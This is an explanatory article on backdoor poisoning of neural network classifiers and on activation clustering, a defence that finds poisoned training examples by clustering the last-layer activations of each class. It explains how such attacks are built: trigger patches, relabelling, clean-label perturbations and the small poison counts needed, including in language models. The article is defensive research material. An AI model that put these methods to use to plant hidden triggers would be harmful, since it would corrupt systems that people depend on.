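# Activation clustering as a defence against backdoor poisoning in neural networks

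## What is a backdoor planted through poisoned training data?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, into a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it by feeding it a large set of labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers agree with the labels. An attacker who can alter or add training examples can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misclassify inputs containing a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text, while it behaves normally on other inputs. The altered or added examples are called poisoned examples. Activation clustering, which researchers at IBM published in 2018, searches a training set for them by grouping the network's internal responses to that data.

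### The stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs). To plant the backdoor, the researchers copied images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Stop signs are the source class, which is the true class of the attacked input, and speed-limit signs are the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to assign. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop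 sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

On ordinary signs the same network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. With the flower as trigger, accuracy was slightly higher than the clean network's. The usual way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy on test images held back from training, but none of those images carries the trigger, so the test never activates the hidden rule. The yellow-square network's accuracy on speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on warning signs rose. But a defender has no clean version of the network to compare it with, and would see only a network that performs about as well as expected.

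Training has no particular reason to sacrifice ordinary accuracy to the backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two terms:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ) over poisoned examples

L is the loss, which measures how far the network's output f is from the label. x̃ is an input containing the trigger, and ỹ is its label, which is the target class in the attacks described here. Because the trigger distinguishes the second group from the first, a network with enough spare capacity can make both terms small.

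Large language models have made the threat more pressing because they learn from text that almost anyone can post online. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the dataset. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), covers a later experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data. The model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of triggered prompts and 0.0% of ordinary ones. The 92.7% figure somewhat overstates the attack's reliability, because the researchers drew 32 answers per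 prompt and counted the attack as successful if even one contained the command.

### What the attacker and the defender control

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was an outside firm paid to train the network, which could change the training settings or even write the weights by hand. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker needs much less control. They attacked face recognition without touching the training process or knowing anything about the network or the rest of its data. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 gave success rates above 90%, and a pair of reading glasses could serve as the trigger.

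In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter some of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot manipulate the training process or the final network. The attacker could be a malicious data curator, a crowdsourcing worker or a compromised data source. The defender trains the network, and so has the full training set and can read every internal value of the trained network. However, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or how much of the data is poisoned, if any.

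Other work makes different assumptions about the defender and the attacker, which matters when comparing defences. Many defences need a clean reference set, a small set of examples the defender knows to be unpoisoned, but activation clustering does not. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) use 250 to 2,000 such images for a dataset of 50,000. They also assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the likely defences, and who can alter up to half of the data. This attacker is much harder to stop than one who posts doctored pictures without this knowledge, because an attacker who knows the defence can shape the poison to get past it.

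### Kinds of poison

The doctored stop signs were corrupted-label poison, meaning that the attacker had changed their labels. A person looking through the speed-limit class would notice a stop sign at once, and even simple software finds some of these mismatches. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank the images in the poisoned set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

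Clean-label poisoning avoids the mismatch between image and label. The attacker takes images that already belong to the target class, adds the trigger and leaves the label unchanged. This alone is largely ineffective. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. If an image plainly shows a bird, the network can predict the label from the bird's features, so training does little to tie the label to the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made each image harder to classify before adding the trigger. In one version, they used a generative model to blend the image towards another class. In the other, they added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to raise a separate network's loss. The trigger then became the easiest pattern to learn, while the images still looked correctly labelled to a human.

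Clean-label attacks require the attacker to poison a larger portion of the data, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) point out in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the vast majority tested only against the easier case of corrupted labels, and that most used simple, visible patches as triggers. A published detection rate probably refers to those conditions unless the paper states otherwise.

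Attackers also choose how to relabel the poisoned examples. In a single-target attack, every poisoned example gets the same target label, whether the source images come from one class or many. In an all-to-all attack, poisoned examples from each class get the label of the next class. Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, relabelling 0s with the trigger as 1s, 1s as 2s, and so on. The network gave more than 99% of triggered digits the shifted label. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean data.

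### Poison rate and class share

Two numbers describe how much of a training set is poisoned. The poison rate, p, is the fraction of all training examples that are poisoned. The class share is the fraction of examples carrying the target label that are poisoned. The class share is the relevant number for activation clustering, which examines one class at a time, and it can be many times larger than the poison rate.

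Suppose a training set has N examples. The attacker has poisoned pN of them, all of which now carry the target label, and genuine, untouched examples of the target class make up a fraction q of the set. The target label then sits on qN + pN examples in total, and N cancels:

class share = p / (q + p)

If a training set has ten classes of equal size and the attacker alters examples only from the nine non-target classes, the genuine target examples remain a fraction q = 0.1 of the set. At a poison rate of 1%, poisoned examples make up 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, of the target class. At a poison rate of 10%, they make up 0.10/0.20, or 50%, and are no longer a minority in the class. (If the attacker appends poisoned copies instead of altering existing examples, the genuine target examples are a slightly smaller fraction of the enlarged set, and the figure is nearer 53%.) With a thousand equal classes,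 a poison rate of 0.1% is enough to fill half of the target class.

The figures differ for other kinds of attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples come from the target class, so each one also reduces q. In an all-to-all attack, relabelling spreads the poison evenly across the classes, so the poisoned share of each class equals the overall poison rate.

| Poison rate, ten equal classes | Class share: corrupted labels, one target | Class share: clean labels, one target | Class share: all-to-all |
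|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 10% |

Papers define "poisoning ratio" differently. Guo, Tondi and Barni use it for the poisoned share of the whole training set in their 2021 overview, but for the poisoned share of the target class in their 2023 paper. A "10% poisoned" dataset may therefore contain several times as many poisoned samples under one definition as under the other.

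### Activations and the last hidden layer

A network processes an input in layers of simple units. The activations are the numbers these units output for a given input. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Gu and colleagues:

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i stands for the activations of layer i, w_i and b_i for the weights and constants that training has set, and φ for the non-linear function; a_0 is the input itself. The last hidden layer, layer L, is the final one before the output. One more weighted sum, followed by a function called softmax that turns scores into probabilities, yields the network's answer:

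y = softmax(w_{L+1} a_L + b_{L+1})

The network's output depends on the input only through a_L, the activations of the last hidden layer, so those activations must contain whatever distinguishes one class from another. The *BadNets* digit classifier converts an image of 784 pixels into 512 activations in this layer, then converts those into ten probabilities. Each training image therefore corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. Activation clustering depends on separation, which means that the poisoned and clean examples of one class form distinct groups in that space.

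### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as the probability that f(T(x)) equals the target label, given that x has a different true label, where f is the network and T adds the trigger. This condition excludes images that really belong to the target class, because any competent network would classify them that way even without a backdoor. Researchers report the rate alongside clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

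A poison detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Since poisoned examples are usually rare, even a low false positive rate can mean many false alarms. For example, if 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. About 85% of the images it discards are therefore clean.

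Some papers, including the original one on activation clustering, instead report accuracy and the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all examples, poisoned or clean, that the detector classifies correctly. The imaginary detector scores 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%. F1 is a fairer measure here because it ignores clean examples that were correctly left unflagged. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The imaginary detector's F1 score is 0.26.

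Many detectors give each example a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn poisoned example scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the poison rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce the large number of false alarms just described.

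Good detection figures do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The imaginary detector misses 50 poisoned images, and about 50 were enough for the face recognition attack, which used a far larger dataset. The direct test is to remove the flagged examples, retrain the network and measure the attack success rate again.

### Where a defence can act, and on what data

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes four points at which a defender can intervene. Before training, the defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure to prevent the model from learning the backdoor. After training, the defender can test the model for a backdoor or try to remove one. Once the model is in use, the defender can screen each input for a trigger. Activation clustering is a search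 of the training data, although it must train a network on that data first.

Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- LISA consists of video frames from a moving car with the US traffic signs marked; for activation clustering, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues cut out the signs and sorted them into five classes.
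- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten equal classes such as birds, frogs and trucks.
- Rotten Tomatoes is a set of film reviews, positive or negative, which the same group poisoned by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and relabelling them as negative.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small, tidy datasets by current standards. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they surveyed had been tested on one or the other, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs in a thousand classes. When they re-ran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than the published figures.

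## Why do poisoned examples show up in a network's activations?

A backdoored network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign doctored with a yellow square the same label, but for different reasons. In the real sign, it detects the features that training has tied to speed-limit signs. In the doctored one, it detects the features of a stop sign as well as the yellow square, and the square causes it to choose the speed-limit label. Chen and colleagues built activation clustering on this difference, which can make the two signs' activations in the last hidden layer quite unlike each other.

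### A worked example with three coordinates

Suppose the last hidden layer has only three units. One responds to features of the target class, one to features of the source class and one to the trigger. (Real layers have hundreds of units and seldom divide the work so neatly.) The output layer then computes a score for each class, using the weights (1, 0, 1) for the target class and (0, 1, 0) for the source class:

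target score = target features + trigger

source score = source features

A clean target example with activations (4, 0, 0) scores 4 for the target class and 0 for the source class. A poisoned example made from a source image might have activations (0, 4, 8). Its source features still count for 4, but the trigger adds 8 on the other side. Both examples get the target label by a margin of 4, and with two classes softmax depends only on the margin, so the network assigns both the same probability, 98.2%. Nobody could tell them apart from the output. In activation space, however, they lie far apart:

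distance = √((4 − 0)² + (0 − 4)² + (0 − 8)²) = √96 ≈ 9.8

Examples with the same answer can have different activations because the answer depends on a single number (target features minus source features plus trigger), and many sets of activations give the same number. Real networks have much larger last hidden layers, so examples with the same answer can differ in far more ways.

| Example | Activations | Target score | Source score | Distance from the clean target example |
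|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean target | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean source | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Poisoned, corrupted label | (0, 4, 8) | 8 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Poisoned, clean label | (4, 0, 8) | 12 | 0 | 8.0 |

Clean-label poison is harder to distinguish from clean examples than corrupted-label poison because the image really does belong to the target class. It has the target features and no source features, so only the trigger coordinate separates it from its neighbours. This matters more when the trigger's signal is weak. The trigger activation needs only to exceed 4 to flip a source image. If it were 5, the corrupted-label example would lie 7.5 from the clean one and the clean-label example only 5. Guo and colleagues (2023) present a similar picture, with the clean examples in a plane and the clean-label poison displaced from it along a third axis. In practice the poisoned image may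 also differ a little in its target features, since attackers such as Turner and colleagues deliberately weaken them.

### Do real networks have a trigger coordinate?

Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to give random wrong labels to signs carrying a backdoor trigger. They then averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan an image for local patterns) separately for clean and triggered signs. Three groups of units responded only when the trigger was present, while the other units' activations hardly changed.

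They then tested whether these units affected classification. After they retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs, the network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. When they multiplied the input weights of the three groups by 20 before retraining, that figure fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the units were probably slightly less specific to the trigger than the averages suggest.

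*UNICORN* (2023) divided the activations of a CIFAR-10 network into those that represent the trigger and the rest, then disturbed the rest using 100 randomly chosen clean images. The attack still succeeded 95.32% of the time, so the trigger's part of the activations was enough to produce the target label, largely regardless of what else the image contained.

The broadest evidence comes from Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, who studied a type of image network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. They took pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations. This gives a direction r in activation space, which may run across many units instead of matching a single one. With r scaled to length 1, they removed it from the weight matrices W that write into the network's running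 representation of the image:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

In the three-coordinate example, this amounts to deleting the trigger coordinate. The poisoned point (0, 4, 8) becomes (0, 4, 0), and the source class has the highest score. Over 33 backdoored models, the edit cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images that received their true label rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The edit failed to remove one attack, which blended a faint picture over the whole image on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The experiment required knowledge of the trigger, which a defender lacks, but it is good evidence that a single direction can account for most of a backdoor's effect.

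### Why the signal is strong

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) explain in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the signal is strong because the trigger must change the label of an image whose other features all point to a different class. In the example, source features worth 4 require a trigger activation above 4, so any network that has learned the backdoor must have amplified a few altered pixels at least that much. This amplification need not make poisoned activations larger overall. When Tran and colleagues compared the lengths of the activation vectors, the poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially. The two groups separated only along a particular direction.

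Another explanation is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut. A yellow square looks the same each time, whereas speed-limit signs vary in size, angle and lighting, so the square is easier to learn. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *FLARE* by following networks through their first ten passes over a poisoned CIFAR-10. When all the poisoned examples had the same target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%, both for a patch and for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Heat maps also showed that the pixels that most influenced the network's answer were concentrated around the patch.

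The shortcut disappeared in all-to-all attacks. Attack success then lagged behind clean accuracy, and the heat maps spread to the object. This makes sense because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network must also recognise the object to assign the next class. Yet Chen and colleagues' method separated all-to-all poison almost perfectly in their digit experiments. Separation does not depend on the trigger being an easy shortcut, at least on handwritten digits.

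### Why clean examples stay together

A strong trigger signal explains why poisoned examples move away from clean ones. The clean examples of a class must also stay reasonably close to one another, or a grouping algorithm may split the class along some natural difference instead. Chen and colleagues suggest why they stay close. To classify ordinary signs, the network has to separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. A doctored stop sign is still mostly a stop sign, so its activations should also differ from those of speed-limit signs. Speed-limit signs with different numbers have the same label, so nothing in training rewards the network for telling them apart, and their activations should differ less.

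They illustrated this with digits, merging the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoning it with doctored 4s, 5s and 6s. In a three-dimensional plot of the activations, the poisoned digits lay together, close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s they were made from, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. One plot of an easy dataset is weak evidence for a general claim, but Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added doctored cars. Their detector, which also uses activations, removed every doctored car in all eight runs they report.

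If training creates the separation, it should be weak or absent in the raw images. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying the same grouping procedure to the pixels of the poisoned MNIST digits. With 10% of each class poisoned, accuracy was 58.6% and the F1 score was 15.8%, compared with nearly 100% on both for activations. Flagging nothing would have given 90% accuracy. For four of the ten digits, the F1 score was below 1%, even though the poisoned images showed a different digit from the rest of the class, such as 0s among the 1s. With 33% poisoned, the pixel results were much better, with 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.38%.

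The contrast at 10% suggests that ordinary differences in handwriting hide a small poisoned group until the network has learned to ignore those differences. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the control on their other datasets, but Tran and colleagues also failed to find the poison when they applied their detector directly to CIFAR-10 images. The signal was too weak even though they had turned off the random shifts and flips usual in training to keep the trigger in place.

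### A force in the other direction

Chen's account assumes that the network keeps the stop-sign features of a doctored stop sign. Training doesn't require this, because the sign is labelled "speed limit". If training continues after the network has fitted all its training labels, the last-layer activations of each class can gather around a single mean, a process called neural collapse. Poisoned examples then gather around the same mean as the clean examples that share their label.

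In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) argues that poisoned examples become near-copies of clean target examples in the last hidden layer. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 1% of the data poisoned, triggered images were indistinguishable from their source class in a plot of the pixels. In a plot of the last hidden layer, triggered images from all nine other classes lay in a compact region near the target class. The argument holds only if they are very near the clean target examples, and Granziol did not measure how much the remaining gap matters. A clustering algorithm could still find a compact group beside the clean examples.

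The measured effect of poisoning on the collapse varies with the dataset. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) used a statistic that grows as examples scatter more widely around their class means. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, it rose from 0.16 for a clean network to 1.35 with 5% of the data poisoned and 5.06 with 20%, as one would expect if poisoned and clean signs stayed separate. On CIFAR-10 there was no significant difference. However, the statistic averages over all classes, so it can miss a small separate group in one of them.

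### Which layer to read

The last hidden layer is a natural choice for detecting poison because everything that determines the label has to pass through it. Chen and colleagues found that detection on MNIST improved when they used only this layer. They reasoned that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which have little to do with the poison and may add noise. Their MNIST network had only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so there were few other layers to try. In a much deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked for removing the backdoor. On average, they detected the most poisoned examples using the second-to-last block of layers.

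Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, give a reason why the best layer for separating poisoned from clean examples may come before the last. They ran six attacks on each of four combinations of dataset and network. At every layer, they measured how closely the activations of clean and triggered test images pointed in the same direction as the average clean target example. The gap between the two groups widened with depth, peaked somewhere in the second half of the network and then narrowed. Clean target images start to resemble their class in earlier layers than triggered images, which resemble it only once the trigger takes effect. For the *BadNets* patch on GTSRB, the two groups were similar by the last layer of the feature extractor, the part of the network before the final classification layers.

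Guo and colleagues disagree that the choice of layer matters much. They compressed the activations with UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They could then distinguish poisoned from clean examples well in every layer. Earlier work comparing layers had used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variation. Some of the apparent differences between layers may therefore come from the compression, which can discard a separation present in the full activations.

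How clearly poisoned examples separate from clean ones also depends on the type of attack. Guo and colleagues tested attacks with one target class at a time, whereas Hou and colleagues included all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. For the all-to-all patch attack, poisoned and clean images were clearly separate at layers 6 and 10 of an 18-layer network, but the separation faded in deeper layers. For the all-to-all warping attack, most layers showed no clear separation. However, their plots mixed images from every class, and deep layers arrange images mainly by class. Poison that seems scattered in such a plot could still form a distinct group within each class, and activation clustering is applied to each class separately.

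In the vision transformers studied by Karayalçin and colleagues, the layers where the trigger appeared also depended on the attack. These networks gather information about the whole image in one summary vector, which they use for the final answer. The trigger usually appeared in that vector over a span of two or three layers. For a given attack, those layers stayed much the same across datasets and poison rates, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot use that regularity to choose a layer in advance.

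## How does activation clustering split a class in two?

Activation clustering uses the separation between poisoned and clean activations to sort training examples. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, including any poison, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender compresses those activations to about ten numbers per example and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two clusters. If the class contains poison, nearly all of it should end up in one cluster. The defender must still work out whether the class contains poison and, if so, which cluster holds it.

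### Training on the untrusted data

The defender trains this first network only to examine the data. It will probably learn any backdoor in the data, so nobody should deploy it before repairing it. The method depends on the network learning the backdoor, because a network that doesn't is unlikely to respond strongly to the trigger.

Training takes by far the most computation. Recording the activations takes one more pass through the data, with the weights fixed, and clustering ten numbers per example is quick. In some networks, the last hidden layer produces a grid of numbers, which the defender flattens into a list so that each training example is still a single point.

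### Grouping by label or by prediction

The next step is to divide the points by class. Deep layers arrange examples mainly by class, so splitting the whole training set in two would probably put some classes in one cluster and the rest in the other. Within a single class, the differences between classes mostly disappear, and the difference between poisoned and clean examples may dominate.

In the text of their paper, Chen and colleagues group the examples by their labels in the training set, but in their pseudocode they group them by the class the trained network predicts. Both methods put an example in the same group if the network predicts its training label.

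Grouping by label and grouping by prediction give different results for examples that the network has failed to fit. Suppose a doctored stop sign is labelled "speed limit", but training ended before the trigger took full effect, so the network still classifies the image as a stop sign. Grouping by label puts the image among the speed-limit signs, where its stop-sign activations stand out, but grouping by prediction puts it among genuine stop signs with similar activations. The defender then probably misses it and leaves it in the training set, where it could help plant the backdoor in the next network.

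Grouping by label seems safer against corrupted-label poison, though it also brings accidental labelling mistakes into the group. A stop sign that an annotator mislabelled as a speed-limit sign may land near the poisoned images, and the defender may discard it with them, but losing a mislabelled image does little harm.

### Compressing the activations

Each point may still have hundreds of coordinates, or hundreds of thousands in some networks. Chen and colleagues reduce these to ten before clustering because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

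A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that examples within a group vary independently in each of d coordinates, with variance 1, and that poisoned and clean examples differ by an additional gap g along one direction. The average squared distance between two examples is then:

same group: 2d

different groups: 2d + g²

If two groups of activations differ by 5 in one coordinate, and every coordinate varies independently with a variance of 1 within each group, then with 512 coordinates the average squared distance is 1,024 between two points in the same group and 1,049 between points in different groups, a difference of about 2%. With only ten coordinates, including the one that separates the groups, the averages are 20 and 45. Real activations do not vary independently, so the contrast between these cases is usually less extreme, but ordinary variation in hundreds of irrelevant coordinates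 can still hide a clear difference in one.

Compressing the activations helps only if it keeps the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions of greatest variation, and a class may have ten kinds of natural variation larger than the effect of a small poisoned group. Chen and colleagues instead used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. In practice, ICA algorithms search for directions along which the data depart from a bell curve.

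Chen et al. found independent component analysis (ICA) more effective than principal component analysis (PCA) but published no figures for the comparison. ICA probably works better partly because it looks for directions in which the data departs from a bell curve. A poisoned class has such a direction, with most examples around one value and the poisoned ones around another. ICA software also usually scales every component to the same variance, so a component in which clean examples vary widely cannot dominate the distances used for clustering. However, common versions of ICA begin with a PCA step that keeps only as many directions as the number of components the user requests. If that step discards the direction that separates poisoned from clean examples, ICA cannot recover it.

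The exact number of components mattered little in the original experiments. Chen and colleagues tried six, ten and fourteen and got roughly equal results.

### Running k-means by hand

The k-means algorithm divides points into k clusters, each with a centre, so that the points lie as close as possible to their own centre. With k = 2, it tries to minimise:

Σ ‖a − μ₁‖² over cluster 1 + Σ ‖a − μ₂‖² over cluster 2

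Here a is the compressed activation vector of one example, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two clusters. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase the sum, and the algorithm stops when no point changes cluster.

Suppose that a class has ten examples and that compression has left a single number for each:

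−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 6, 6

The eight values near zero are clean and the two 6s are poisoned, but the algorithm isn't given these labels. The starting centres are 0 and 1, both inside the clean group.

| Round | Centres before | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Centres after | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 6, 6 | −0.33 and 3.5 | 26.3 |
| 2 | −0.33 and 3.5 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 6, 6 | 0 and 6 | 4 |
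| 3 | 0 and 6 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 6, 6 | 0 and 6 | 4 |

In the first round, the two 1s join the 6s because they lie exactly on the second centre. That centre then moves to 3.5, the mean of the 1s and 6s. The 1s are now closer to the first centre, so they switch clusters in the second round. No value changes cluster in the third round, so the algorithm stops with eight clean values in one cluster and two poisoned values in the other. With all ten values in a single cluster, the sum of squares would be 61.6.

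Starting from −1 and 0 takes one more round and gives the same answer. On less tidy data, different starting centres can lead to different final clusters, so software commonly runs k-means several times and keeps the result with the lowest sum.

The algorithm also splits a class that contains no poison. Without the two 6s, the same starting centres put −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 in one cluster and 1, 1 in the other. This split improves the algorithm's measure, the sum of squares, from 4 to 1.33, even though all eight values are clean. A small second cluster therefore does not prove poisoning, so the defender needs a further test.

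Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods. DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned, Gaussian mixture models fit overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the data, and affinity propagation doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. They found k-means the best of the four for speed and accuracy, but again gave no figures.

### How well the clusters matched the poison

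On all three of their datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the two clusters matched the poisoned and clean examples almost exactly.

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% of each class | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10% of the negative class | 100% | 100% |

The MNIST figures are averages over the ten digits. Five digits had perfect scores, and the lowest accuracy was 99.89%, for images labelled 0. Results with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned were nearly identical.

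The accuracy and F1 score that Chen and colleagues report for the 0s do not quite fit a class that is 10% poisoned. At that share, an accuracy of 99.89% implies an F1 score of about 99.45%, but they report 99.83%, which fits a share of 33%. Some of the figures may have come from the 33% experiment. Either way, the method separated the poisoned digits from the clean ones almost perfectly.

The MNIST attack was all-to-all, so every class contained poison. Those scores therefore don't measure how many examples the method would flag in a class without poison, and an attack on one digit leaves nine such classes.

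For the film reviews, the two clusters contained 4,798 and 479 examples. The smaller cluster is 10% of the size of the larger one and 9.1% of the two combined. The "10%" therefore appears to be the ratio of added reviews to original negative ones, and the class share, as defined earlier, was 9.1%.

### Classes with several kinds of member

In these basic experiments, each class was fairly uniform and its poison came from a single source class. Real classes can be more varied, and k-means with k = 2 can draw only one boundary. It might split a varied class along a natural difference and leave the poison mixed in with one cluster. Poison from several source classes might also form several groups, and k-means could then isolate one group and leave the others among the clean examples.

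Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities. In some experiments, they used the class that merges the digits 7, 8 and 9. They also added doctored stop signs and speed-limit signs to LISA's warning-sign class, which includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

| Target class | Source of the poison | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged 7, 8 and 9 | Digit 6 | 99.78% | 99.93% |
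| Digit 0 | Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| Digit 0 | Separate classes 7, 8 and 9 | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Merged 7, 8 and 9 | Digits 4, 5 and 6 | 99.68% | 99.9% |
| Warning signs | Stop signs and speed-limit signs | 100% | 100% |

The fourth experiment combined a varied target class with several sources, and the method still misclassified only about one example in a thousand. The poison made from 4s, 5s and 6s all went into the same cluster, so either the trigger or the difference from the clean digits must have affected the clustering more than the differences among the three source digits.

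These experiments are less demanding than they may appear, because training does not reward the network for distinguishing images that share a label. They show that variety in the images does not necessarily make k-means clusters misleading if the network has learned to ignore that variety. A class whose natural subgroups remain far apart in the activations would be a harder test.

The amount of poison was also large. Chen and colleagues poisoned 30% of the warning-sign class so that the network would learn both backdoors more easily. They poisoned 15% of the merged digit class, using 4s, 5s and 6s.

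### Conditions the experiments left out

All the networks were small by current standards. The MNIST classifier had four layers of weights, the traffic-sign classifier was a variant of a 2014 convolutional design, and the review classifier was a simple convolutional network. None of the datasets had more than ten classes. A larger network's last layer may represent the trigger differently or keep more of the natural variation within a class.

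The experiments also did not test small poisoned shares of a class. The smallest was about 9%, in the film reviews. On LISA, Chen and colleagues could not create a working backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target class, so they had no successful attack to detect at that level. Other attacks need far less poison, and k-means may fail to separate a small group because a few distant points add little to the sum it minimises.

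All the poisoned samples had corrupted labels, which makes them easier to separate than clean-label poison. The triggers were simple and fixed: a few inverted pixels in a corner, an imitation Post-it note, or a signature at the end of a review.

Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to evade the method by making poisoned examples produce the same activations as clean target examples. They argued that this would be difficult for someone who does not control the network's design or training settings, and they saw no obvious way to do it. But they did not test such an attack, and they called for further work.

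### The software

Chen and colleagues released the method as part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library for testing and defending machine learning models. IBM Research announced the addition in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. Chen and colleagues also had a paper on the method at an AI safety workshop in Honolulu in January 2019.

The method is called ActivationDefence in the library. The user supplies a trained classifier, the training examples and their labels. The software groups the examples by label, as in the text of the original paper, and returns a report and a list that marks each example 1 for clean or 0 for suspected poison. If the user knows which examples are poisoned, as in an experiment, the software can also count how many it marked correctly and incorrectly.

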